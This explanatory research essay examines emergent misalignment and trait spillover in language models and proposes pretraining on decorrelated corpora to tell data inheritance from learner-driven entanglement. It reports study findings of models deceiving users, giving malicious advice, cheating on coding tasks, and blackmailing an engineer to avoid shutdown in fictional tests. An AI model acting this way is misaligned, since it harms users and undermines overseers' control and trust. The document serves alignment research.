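# Decorrelated training data as a test of why traits move together in language models

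## Why training one trait changes others, and two explanations

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers shape its behaviour by training it on examples, and training aimed at one trait often changes others. A model that learned to write unsafe computer code went on to praise Nazis, and a model that learned better conduct in conversations about health cheated less at programming. The two broad explanations are that traits may move together because they occur together in the human writing the model learned from, or because of how neural networks store and update behaviour. A decorrelated corpus is training text in which one of a speaker's traits can't be used to predict the others, and training on it could help to tell these explanations apart.

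### How a model acquires its traits

Training begins with pretraining on a very large collection of books, news articles, computer code and web forums. At each point in a document, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual continuation slightly more likely. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not consistently act as an assistant.

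To predict human writing well, a model needs some representation of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a base model continuing a story about Linda, who wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the continuation, David wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. A persona is the set of traits, values and style that stays constant across one speaker's text and that a model can learn to imitate.

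Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and adjust the weights to improve the Assistant's replies. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce sample replies. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own replies, a grader scores them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers can train the finished assistant further in the same ways. Narrow fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples of one behaviour in one kind of situation.

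This procedure can also change the model's behaviour in other situations, because the same weights produce its answers on every subject. An adjustment that makes bad code more likely may also alter what the model writes about money. Yet neural networks can learn very specific, almost memorised behaviours, as the researcher Owain Evans points out in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. An explanation therefore has to show why the change often spreads here instead of staying narrow.

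A trait is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour, such as honesty, kindness or obedience. Researchers measure it as a rate over many prompts. Spillover is a change in an untrained trait caused by narrow fine-tuning on another trait. Entanglement is the existing link between traits that spillover reveals.

### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known case comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a result they had found by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The users had not asked for the vulnerability, and the answers did not mention it. When asked about unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave malicious advice, deceived the user or praised the Nazis. The researchers used the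 term "emergent misalignment" to mean that narrow fine-tuning on a harmful behaviour makes a model misbehave across unrelated subjects.

Two comparison datasets narrowed down the cause. The misalignment disappeared when the answers contained secure code. It also mostly disappeared when the code was just as insecure as before but the user had asked for it, say for a class on computer security. The only difference was that the code was now a teaching aid instead of a hidden trap, so insecure code alone cannot account for the effect.

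Evans describes the model as giving a mixture of answers, aligned on one attempt at a question and misaligned on the next attempt at the same question. The misalignment rate also depended heavily on the format of the dialogue. In later tests on base models, Betley and colleagues found a rate of 58.2% after training on insecure code and 2.6% after training on secure code when the model's turns were labelled "Assistant". When the turns were labelled "User_2", the rates were 5.6% and 1.6%.

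Weaker models showed much less of the effect on this dataset. Evans tentatively suggests that a model must recognise both the hidden flaw and the user's ignorance of it before it can treat the example as deceit.

Later work also found the effect outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every dataset produced broad misalignment. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a different model, although a reward carries far less information than a written example. It took only about 120 examples of secure code to reduce the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1%,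 and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

### Good behaviour spreads as well

If only vices spread, one might suspect that narrow fine-tuning simply breaks the safety training. Two studies from 2026 make that an incomplete account.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned the company's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. This cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned openly about ethics.

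A different dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, worked better still. Three million tokens of this material (a token is a word or part of one) matched the best result from about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better on a wider assessment of conduct. Without Claude's rewriting of the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave, the misconduct rate was 19%. Good conduct therefore spread readily from some examples but hardly at all from others. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the reasons given in the examples made the difference, but they can't fully explain how.

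In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a reinforcement learning mix with conversations in which the model was rewarded for fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a stricter version, the added conversations were only about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score on impossible coding tasks that encourage cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

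The subject matter of the conversations was not enough to produce these improvements. When the team kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly. But the improvements are limited evidence that training one trait changes others, because a trait can spread to a new subject without changing a second trait. For example, rewarding honesty about medicine may also make a model more honest about code. Testing for spillover between traits requires training and measuring them separately.

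### How far the other traits move

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, did so for 24 traits in three models. They raised one trait at a time by four methods: a standing instruction, eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 sample answers, and reinforcement learning. A separate language model then scored the answers for every trait from 0 to 100. The researchers converted the scores to log-odds, so that movement near the ends of the scale would not look too small, averaged them over the test prompts and divided by their standard deviation. The spillover from trait A to trait B is then a simple difference:

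S(A→B) = score of B after raising A − score of B before

Across 237 successful runs, the untrained traits moved a median of 0.27 times as far as the target trait, and the ratio was similar for each method. Some of these changes would be hard to guess. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 units, and fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised its tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10.

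Part of this has little to do with the trait the researchers chose. Each model tended to shift in its own direction whatever the target, and that average shift alone predicted fine-tuning spillover with a rank correlation of 0.58 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). One model, Qwen3.5-9B, drifted back towards its base model. Hunter and colleagues suggest that further training of any kind may undo some of what post-training did. If so, several traits can move at once because post-training had installed them together, and an experiment on entanglement has to subtract this drift before attributing a change to a link between two particular traits.

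A further difficulty, which the team acknowledges, is that a natural answer showing one trait usually contains hints of others. A cooperative reply, for instance, may also sound deferential. The team therefore cannot tell from its results how much spillover comes from the model and how much from the sample answers.

### Data inheritance and learner-driven entanglement

Data inheritance is the hypothesis that traits are entangled in a model because they are correlated in the text it was trained on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one writer in ten is malicious, that malicious writers sabotage half the code they write, and that everyone else sabotages one piece in a hundred. A reader who sees one sabotaged piece should raise the probability that its writer is malicious from 10% to about 85% (0.05 / 0.059). If both groups sabotaged code equally often, the probability would stay at 10%.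 On this hypothesis, fine-tuning makes a model draw a similar inference about the character it is imitating. Spillover between traits should therefore match their correlations in the training text, and should disappear in a model pretrained on text without those correlations.

Learner-driven entanglement is the hypothesis that the network's architecture, starting weights or training method links traits even when the data do not. It predicts that some spillover, called residual spillover, will remain after pretraining on a decorrelated corpus. The two hypotheses could both be true, and the practical question may be how much each contributes.

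Human traits also vary together, but the causes may include genes and upbringing, which a language model lacks. A model that shows a human-like pattern must have acquired it from its data or from how it learns. The resemblance is modest. Hunter and colleagues found that known correlations among human traits predicted fine-tuning spillover with a rank correlation of only 0.32.

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is the best-known form of data inheritance. On this account, a model learns many personas in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character would give that reply. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's code is probably malicious in other ways, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. Training on insecure code that a user requested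 should not have this effect, because someone who writes it is just following instructions. This fits the results from the 2025 comparison datasets well, and it fits the greater success of examples that include ethical explanations.

Even so, one step of the account depends on the learner. A model could fit the insecure-code data by becoming an assistant that is malicious when writing Python and decent everywhere else. Evans argues that such a character is strange and would hardly appear in pretraining text, so a broadly bad one is more probable from the start. Marks and colleagues add a reason about the learner, which is that deep learning probably favours reusing existing machinery over building something new.

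Experiments on the training process have not distinguished between the two explanations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule in search of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Models do seem to learn bad behaviour in general more easily than bad behaviour in one area. This might be because villains in books and forums tend to be bad all round, or because a network can represent general badness more simply than badness confined to one area.

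The sharpest criticism of the persona account comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), in which Li, Dai and colleagues used the original model's internal activations to measure how far each test prompt lay from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, more distant prompts drew less malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent relationship between distance and malice. A wholesale change of character should affect answers at any distance from the training data, so this result counts against the simplest version of the persona account. It is much weaker evidence against data inheritance in general, because pretraining text largely determines which prompts the model represents as similar.

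### Why a shared internal feature does not settle the matter

Researchers could try to tell which explanation is right by looking inside the network. Wang and colleagues did something close to this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, many of which people can interpret. One feature became more active in all the emergently misaligned models they examined. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that in pretraining text the feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a villain in fan fiction. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues summarise,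 found comparable "persona vectors" for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, which both prompts and training data can strengthen or weaken.

Researchers disagree about how general these features are. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a sister model trained on bad medical advice. This raised the medical model's rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing that model's own direction cut the rate to 1.3%.

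Even if every misaligned model shared a single feature, both data inheritance and learner-driven entanglement would predict it. Under data inheritance, the network meets cruelty, deceit and contempt in the same speakers, so it can represent them more efficiently together. Under learner-driven entanglement, the network may lack room to store separate traits apart, so it stores them in overlapping directions, and training that pushes on one then moves the others. The feature's response to villains in pretraining text fits both explanations, because a villain who is both cruel and deceitful would activate a combined feature whether the text or the network had combined the traits. Wang and colleagues were also likely to find features that respond to such text, because they trained their autoencoder on pretraining data, expecting the important features to form during pretraining. Steering shows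 that the feature helps cause the behaviour, but not why one feature came to govern so many traits. Finding out requires changing the text while keeping the network and its training the same.

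## The experiment that would separate the two explanations

The experiment pretrains several copies of one untrained model, each on a different version of the same text. The versions differ only in how often honesty, kindness and obedience occur together in the same speaker. Every copy then gets the same post-training, the same narrow fine-tuning on one of the three traits, and the same tests of all three. Spillover that follows the correlations in the text is evidence of data inheritance, and any that remains when the text lacks those correlations is residual spillover. A literature search in December 2026 found no published study that carries out the whole design. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using small models pretrained on artificial sequences.

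### Three corpora with the same traits in different combinations

Each arm, or branch, of the experiment has its own pretraining corpus, which has to let the model learn that traits belong to speakers. As Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, persona and situation together predict what someone does, so the same persona can behave differently in different situations. Each document would therefore follow one speaker through three situations: one where a lie would be convenient, one where somebody needs comfort, and one where somebody in charge gives an instruction. If each document showed only one of these, the model could learn how common each trait is but not which traits occur together.

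Three traits, each present or absent, make eight possible profiles. The table shows one way to divide the speakers among them, as percentages of each corpus.

| Profile | Correlated arm | Independent arm | Reversed arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, kind, obedient | 35 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Honest, kind, disobedient | 5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Honest, unkind, obedient | 5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Honest, unkind, disobedient | 5 | 12.5 | 35 |
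| Dishonest, kind, obedient | 5 | 12.5 | 35 |
| Dishonest, kind, disobedient | 5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Dishonest, unkind, obedient | 5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Dishonest, unkind, disobedient | 35 | 12.5 | 5 |

In every arm, half the speakers are honest, half are kind and half are obedient. Otherwise, a corpus with more liars would probably produce a less honest model before any fine-tuning, and the arms would have different baselines.

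In the correlated arm, any two of the three traits (honesty, kindness and obedience) have a correlation of 0.6. In the reversed arm, honesty has a correlation of −0.6 with both kindness and obedience, which keep their correlation of 0.6 with each other. No corpus could give all three pairs a correlation of −0.6, because if honest speakers tend to be unkind and disobedient, unkindness and disobedience will tend to occur in the same people. When each trait occurs in half the speakers, the three correlations cannot all be below −1/3.

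One way to keep everything else equal is to write the scenes first and assign them to speakers afterwards. Every arm then contains the same scenes of lying, comforting and refusing, and only their grouping into speakers differs. Each profile also needs the same mix of subjects and styles. If liars and unkind people both wrote mostly in slang, for example, slang could link the two traits in the model even though they were uncorrelated across the profiles.

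Matching of this kind is possible in full-scale pretraining. Minder and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. To prevent the models in one arm from learning from harmful documents, they left those documents in place and switched off only the training signal from them, so each batch still matched the batch in the unfiltered run.

Fine-tuning an existing model on decorrelated text would take much less compute than training a new one, but the existing model has already learned from ordinary writing. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the internal directions corresponding to traits appear early in pretraining, and that directions taken from those early stages can still steer the model after post-training. Zhang and colleagues also found that the scores of 60% to 85% of emergently misaligned models still correlated significantly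 with the pretrained model's scores on two sets of questions, one of 1,414 ordinary user questions and one of 320 questions about harm. Links between traits could survive fine-tuning in the same way, so the model has to be trained on decorrelated text from the start.

### What independence requires

Write h, k and o for whether a speaker is honest, kind and obedient. The traits are independent if, for each of the eight profiles,

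P(h, k, o) = P(h) × P(k) × P(o)

Each trait appears in half the speakers, so every profile must make up 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 of the corpus, the 12.5% in the table.

Checking the traits two at a time is not enough to show that they are all independent. *A Course on Elementary Probability Theory* (2017) gives an example, which it credits to Bernstein, in which someone draws at random one of four cards numbered 112, 121, 211 and 222. Suppose each card describes a speaker, and a 1 in the first position means the speaker is honest, a 1 in the second means kind, and a 1 in the third means obedient. Each trait appears on two of the four cards, and each pair of traits appears together on exactly one. The probability of being both honest and kind is therefore 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Every correlation between two traits is zero, but any two traits together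 determine the third.

But no card has all three traits, although 1/8 of the speakers would have all three if the traits were independent. Every card has either two traits or none, so any two traits determine the third.

Checking only pairs of traits could ruin the experiment without anyone noticing, so the corpus builder has to count all eight combinations of honesty, obedience and kindness. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on dishonest answers that all do what the user asked, as an assistant's answers usually do. The only dishonest and obedient speaker in the corpus, on card 211, is also kind. Data inheritance therefore predicts that the model will become kind every time. A team that had checked only the pairs would expect no change in kindness and would attribute the whole change to the learner.

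Using too few speakers creates a similar problem. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, trained small networks on equations attributed to a few invented agents. In one version, three of these agents were each truthful about only two of four arithmetic operators, so no agent was truthful in general. The networks then had to predict how a new agent would use an operator it had not yet used. They predicted false answers for the agent with the most truthful record, because the most similar agent in the training data was untruthful about that operator. Three speakers are too few to make four traits independent, and the networks learned the accidental pattern. Drawing profiles at random for 100 speakers would typically leave accidental correlations of about 0.1. Assigning equal numbers of speakers to the eight profiles removes them.

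### From pretraining to measurement

The next step is to turn each base model into an assistant. Ordinary post-training would spoil the independent arm, because it teaches the Assistant to be honest, kind and obedient together. A better version would teach the dialogue format and leave the rate of each trait at about 50%.

The experiment also requires the Assistant to draw on the speakers in the pretraining text. Otherwise, differences between the corpora will not show up in its behavior. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on stories in which helpful, friendly characters talk about crows in response to a trigger. The Assistant, which resembles those characters, picked up the habit. But Minder and colleagues found that an aligned persona in the pretraining text helped less when the post-training dialogues did not match it. If no arm shows spillover, post-training may have stopped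 the Assistant from drawing on what the model learned in pretraining. The correlated arm tests for this, since spillover should appear there under either hypothesis.

The next step is narrow fine-tuning, which for dishonesty might use a few thousand false answers to factual questions. Such answers leave little room for kindness or obedience, but they can still sound warm or curt and follow or ignore a request to be brief. These features should vary at random, so that a false answer is as likely to be warm as cold. Hunter and colleagues cleaned their data by scoring every sample answer on every other trait, removing questions that affected more than one unintended trait, and having a language model rewrite them. In an earlier version of their experiment, models trained on answers by Qwen3-8B shifted towards Qwen3-8B's own traits, with a correlation of 0.90, so all arms should share one fine-tuning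 dataset.

Random variation in the answers can hide a difference between arms that use the same data, though it cannot create one. If half the false answers are conspicuously kind, the model learns directly that this Assistant is kind half the time, which works against any inference from the pretraining text. The answers should therefore reveal as little as possible about kindness and obedience, and the writers should randomise only the hints they can't remove.

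The team then measures all three traits on new prompts and compares the rates with those before fine-tuning. Some of the change will be drift, the shift that almost any further training causes. Hunter and colleagues estimated this drift by fine-tuning three copies of each model on answers meant to show no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, care for the user fell by 0.34 units after this neutral training and by an average of 0.99 units after training for other traits, so a neutral control may account for only part of the drift.

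Training another copy in the opposite direction would help separate drift from effects that depend on the direction of training. Suppose that dishonesty training raises unkindness by 20 points and honesty training also raises it, by 6 points. If the link is equally strong in both directions, 13 of the 20 points are drift and the other 7 depend on direction.

The experiment should target each trait in turn. When every trait occurs in half the speakers, a dishonest speaker is as likely to be unkind as an unkind speaker is to be dishonest, so data inheritance predicts equal spillover in both directions. In ordinary models, Hunter and colleagues found that under supervised fine-tuning, the spillover from one trait to another was only weakly correlated with the reverse spillover (rank correlation 0.18). This result is compatible with inheritance because traits are not equally common in ordinary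 text. A large asymmetry would be harder to explain by inheritance if it appeared with the balanced corpora.

Each arm needs seven fine-tuning runs: three traits in two directions, and one neutral run. Five repetitions with different starting weights would take 15 pretraining runs and produce 105 fine-tuned models, not counting any repeats at different training strengths.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that after post-training every model is honest in half its answers and kind in half, and that fine-tuning then makes it dishonest in every answer. Suppose also that the fine-tuning answers contain no evidence about kindness and that the team has already subtracted drift.

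In the correlated arm, 40% of speakers are honest and kind, 10% are honest and unkind, 10% are dishonest and kind, and 40% are dishonest and unkind. Under data inheritance, the model treats its new dishonesty as evidence about the character it is playing:

P(unkind | dishonest) = 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8

The model's rate of unkind answers should therefore rise from 50% to 80%. In the independent arm, half the dishonest speakers are unkind, so the rate should stay at 50%. In the reversed arm, 10% of speakers are dishonest and unkind while 40% are dishonest and kind, so the rate should fall to 20%. When each trait occurs in half the speakers, the predicted shift is 50 percentage points multiplied by the correlation.

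Suppose the team measures a rise of 30 points in the correlated arm and 12 points in the independent arm. The 12 points are residual spillover, which can't come from a correlation between honesty and kindness in the text, because that arm's text had none.

A team that ran only the correlated arm might wrongly conclude that the learner contributes nothing, because the arm's 30 points are exactly what full inheritance predicts. If the two influences add up, the text accounts for only 18 of those points. The model would then be drawing a weaker inference from the correlation than an ideal reasoner would, and a link from another source would account for the other 12 points.

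The table shows the change in unkindness, in percentage points, that each account predicts.

| Account | Correlated arm | Independent arm | Reversed arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data inheritance only | +30 | 0 | −30 |
| A fixed link in the learner only | +12 | +12 | +12 |
| Both, added together | +30 | +12 | −6 |

The reversed arm tests the additive account, which is the simplest one. A result far from −6 would mean that the text and the learner interact in some more complicated way.

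### Why reversing the correlation is the sharper test

Data inheritance predicts no effect in the independent arm, but a flawed experiment could also produce no effect. The model may be too small to learn stable speakers, the fine-tuning may be too weak, or the test prompts may give the model no occasion to be unkind. A null result is therefore weak evidence for inheritance, although an effect in the correlated arm would strengthen it.

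Data inheritance predicts that a model trained on the reversed corpus would become kinder when it learned to lie, only because that corpus has so many kind liars. This would be strange in an ordinary model. None of the failures above would produce it, and neither would general damage from fine-tuning, which should push kindness in the same direction in every arm.

Imperfect text is also less of a problem in the reversed arm. If the builders of the independent corpus overlooked a correlation of 0.1 between honesty and kindness, inheritance would predict a rise of 5 points, which the team would wrongly count as residual. The same oversight in the reversed arm would weaken the correlation from −0.6 to −0.5, but inheritance would still predict a fall of 25 points. By the same formula, an overlooked correlation would have to be 0.24 to account for the whole 12-point residual, and an audit of the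 corpus has a fair chance of detecting one that large.

This test could not rule out one version of the learner explanation. A network might save space by storing traits together, but only when they occur together in its training text. The link would then depend partly on how the network stores traits, but it would still reverse if the correlation in the text were reversed. In this experiment, such a link would count as data inheritance, because changing the data would be enough to change it.

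### Comparing the arms at equal strength

The worked example assumed that every model became completely dishonest. Real fine-tuning will shift the target trait more in some arms than in others, and the spillover will vary with it. In the runs by Hunter and colleagues, the untrained traits moved more on average when the target trait moved more, with a rank correlation of 0.45.

Incomplete fine-tuning can hide the effect of the correlations. Suppose fine-tuning in the correlated arm reaches only 70% dishonesty. If the dishonest answers are unkind 80% of the time and the honest ones 20% of the time, the overall rate of unkindness is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. That is 12 points above the 50% baseline, the same rise as in a fully dishonest model from the independent arm, so the team would conclude that the correlations in the text made no difference.

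The most detailed measurements of this relationship come from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, a study published in November. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or on sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. Each training set covered one subject, such as medicine, and the researchers then measured how often the same behaviour appeared in other subjects. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data, the length of training and several other settings, and found that the two rates followed an approximate line:

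Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. This stretches the ends of the scale, where a small change in percentage points can reflect a large change in the model. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads as training gets stronger, and α sets the height of the line.

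The line fit closely when training could change every layer of the network. It explained 97% of the variation across models and settings for unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs, and at least 90% in each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line.

If the slope is 0.6, close to the measured slope for medicine and repairs, and α is −0.5, an invented value, a model that shows the trained behaviour in 50% of its answers will show it in 31% of its answers in the new subject. That figure rises to 54% at a trained rate of 84%, and to 77% at a trained rate of 98%. Two arms of the experiment could therefore differ by more than 20 points just because one learned the trained behaviour better.

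Mukherjee and colleagues studied how one behaviour spread to new subjects, whereas this experiment tests how training on one trait affects a different trait. Their line may not hold between traits, so the team would have to check its shape for honesty and kindness. The team also could not use a line fitted to other models to correct for unequal training. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the unsafe-advice rates of a model left out of the fit, the typical error was about 10 points, almost as large as the 12-point residual in the example. The slope also varied between models. For unsafe advice that spread from extreme sports to medicine, it was 0.16 in OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other four.

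The safer course is to fine-tune each arm at several strengths, plot unkindness against dishonesty, and compare the arms where their dishonesty is equal. The comparison has to include strongly trained models, because comparing only weakly trained ones can miss most of the difference between arms. Mukherjee and colleagues paired runs that had changed only the first three layers with runs that had changed only the last three, and matched their trained rates to within two points. Across all 1,450 comparisons, unsafe advice in the new subject was typically 2 points lower in the runs that had changed the last layers. Where both runs had a trained rate of at least 50%, it was typically 28 points lower.

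All arms also need the same judge, the language model that labels the answers. A judge given the study's main safety instructions labeled 25.4% of 547,156 answers as unsafe, while the stricter rubric from the original insecure-code study gave 4.3% on the same answers. The slopes for medicine and repairs varied much less, from 0.56 to 0.70 across three judging methods, which is another reason to compare whole curves instead of single rates.

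### What the residual does not identify

A residual of 12 points would show that the correlations in the pretraining text are not the whole cause, but it would not show that neural networks link honesty and kindness by nature. The residual combines the effects of everything the arms share: the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes of weights), the starting weights and the post-training. Separating these effects would take a second set of experiments, most of which need only the independent arm.

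The first step is to vary the random seed, which shows whether there is a stable residual to explain. A seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training text. If the residual is 12 points with one seed, −9 with another and 2 with a third, chance ties the traits together differently in different networks. If it stays near 12 points, something that all the seeds share causes it. Hunter and colleagues used one seed per run, so their spillover scores can't show which is the case. They found similar spillover in different models after the same fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.71. This suggests that accidents of the starting weights are not the main cause, but two of the three models were versions of the same one, and all three had learned from human writing.

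Changing the network's width (the number of values each layer can hold at once) would test whether traits share space because space is short. If they do, the residual should shrink in wider models. If it stays the same, lack of space is probably not the reason.

The fine-tuning method is easier to vary. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of new ones. An adapter might have to move several traits together because it has fewer ways to move one alone. This effect seems small, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that the slopes for adapters and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B. The choice of layers made a larger difference. The slope for unsafe advice spreading from medicine to repairs was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last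 three. Sycophancy spread about equally in both cases, so the team can't assume that a result for one trait holds for another.

These runs all used the AdamW optimiser with different settings. Changing the settings moved models along a line without much changing its slope, but this is no evidence about other optimisers. A direct test would train the independent arm again with a different optimiser.

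Post-training is a likely cause of the link between traits, because Qwen3.5-9B consistently drifted back towards its base model. Hunter and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the average drift of each trait and the difference between the base model and the finished assistant. The same could happen in a model whose pretraining text made honesty and kindness uncorrelated. The team could test this with three versions of the independent-arm model: one with no post-training, one with post-training on honesty alone, and one with post-training on all three traits. If fine-tuning on dishonesty lowers kindness only in the last version, post-training created the link. This comparison and the one between adapters and full fine-tuning both reuse existing models, so they need much less compute than changing the width or the seed, which requires pretraining again.

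## What theory and small networks show about the learner's part

An explanation of residual spillover must show how a network could link honesty with kindness when nothing in its training text does. The mechanism researchers understand best is a lack of room to store concepts separately.

### Five features in two dimensions

A network stores its intermediate results as lists of numbers called activations. Many researchers think that each feature, a property of the input such as "written in French", corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A space with 1,000 dimensions can contain at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles.

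Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect in networks small enough to analyse completely. Such a network compresses a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. WᵀW measures how much each direction overlaps with every other, b is a list of learned constants, the biases, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. In the basic experiments, the features are independent of one another and each is usually zero, so the data resemble a decorrelated corpus, and any link between two features comes from the network.

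When five equally important features share two dimensions and each is active 5% of the time, the trained network arranges their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. If the directions have length 1 and we ignore the bias, turning on one feature at strength 1 adds cos 72° = 0.31 to the readout of each neighbour and cos 144° = −0.81 to the readout of each far feature, before the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues call these unwanted contributions "interference".

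The network can remove most of the interference from its output. If the far features are inactive, the ReLU turns their −0.81 into zero. A negative bias can cancel the 0.31, and longer directions make up for the signal that the bias removes. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a single feature at strength 1 produces an output of 1, and its neighbours' outputs are 0. Weaker signals come out too low, though, and a feature at strength 0.5 produces an output of only 0.28.

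The network has more trouble when two features are active at once. In the version without a bias, if two far features are both on at strength 1, the network outputs only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for each. If these directions stood for honesty and kindness, and fine-tuning pushed the activations towards honesty, a kind answer would become much less kind. This would be learner-driven entanglement, because the training data never linked the two traits.

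Features interfere when they are active together, but representing an extra feature also reduces the network's errors. If features are rarely active, they seldom interfere, so representing the extra one reduces error overall. In a version where the five features differ in importance and are active most of the time, the network represents only the two most important, at right angles. In the pentagon, making just one feature more common pushes the other features' directions away from it. Pretraining on extra toxic text may have the same effect on a model's representation of toxicity.

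This is a reason to expect little interference between honesty and kindness. Both matter in a large share of human writing, so a network thousands of dimensions wide should have plenty of room to represent them separately, and should crowd rarer features together instead. But Elhage and colleagues caution that it's very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

The pentagon also implies that a link caused by superposition should depend on the random seed. Five interchangeable features can go around a pentagon in 12 equally good orders, and the starting weights determine which order the network learns. Any two features are neighbours in half of these orders, which makes the link between them +0.31. In the other half, the link is −0.81. If superposition caused the 12-point residual in the worked example, the residual should vary between seeds and might change sign.

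### When features occur together

Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks on correlated features. When the networks had enough room, they placed correlated features at right angles. With less room, they placed them close together, so that activating one raised the readout of the other, and with very little, they merged them into a single direction. Anticorrelated features tended to share space by pointing in opposite directions, and they rarely interfered with each other because they seldom occurred together.

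A link of this kind follows the correlations in the text, so the reversed arm does not distinguish it from an inference about the speaker's character. Comparing wider and narrower networks might distinguish the two. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that researchers have mostly studied superposition with sparse, uncorrelated features. The theory is therefore least developed for the kind of data that ordinary models learn from.

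In a larger study, image models inherited correlations from their training data. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 models designed to represent each factor of an image, such as an object's size or colour, in a separate part of their internal code. When the researchers correlated two factors in the training images, the two were also correlated in the code. The researchers could remove this correlation afterwards with a small number of labelled images, or prevent it by giving the models some information about the factors during training.

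The models that Träuble and colleagues trained reproduced the correlation in their training data, even though the training method favoured separate factors. This is good evidence that correlated data can entangle a representation. It is weaker evidence about spillover, because they did not fine-tune a model on one factor and test whether its behaviour on another changed.

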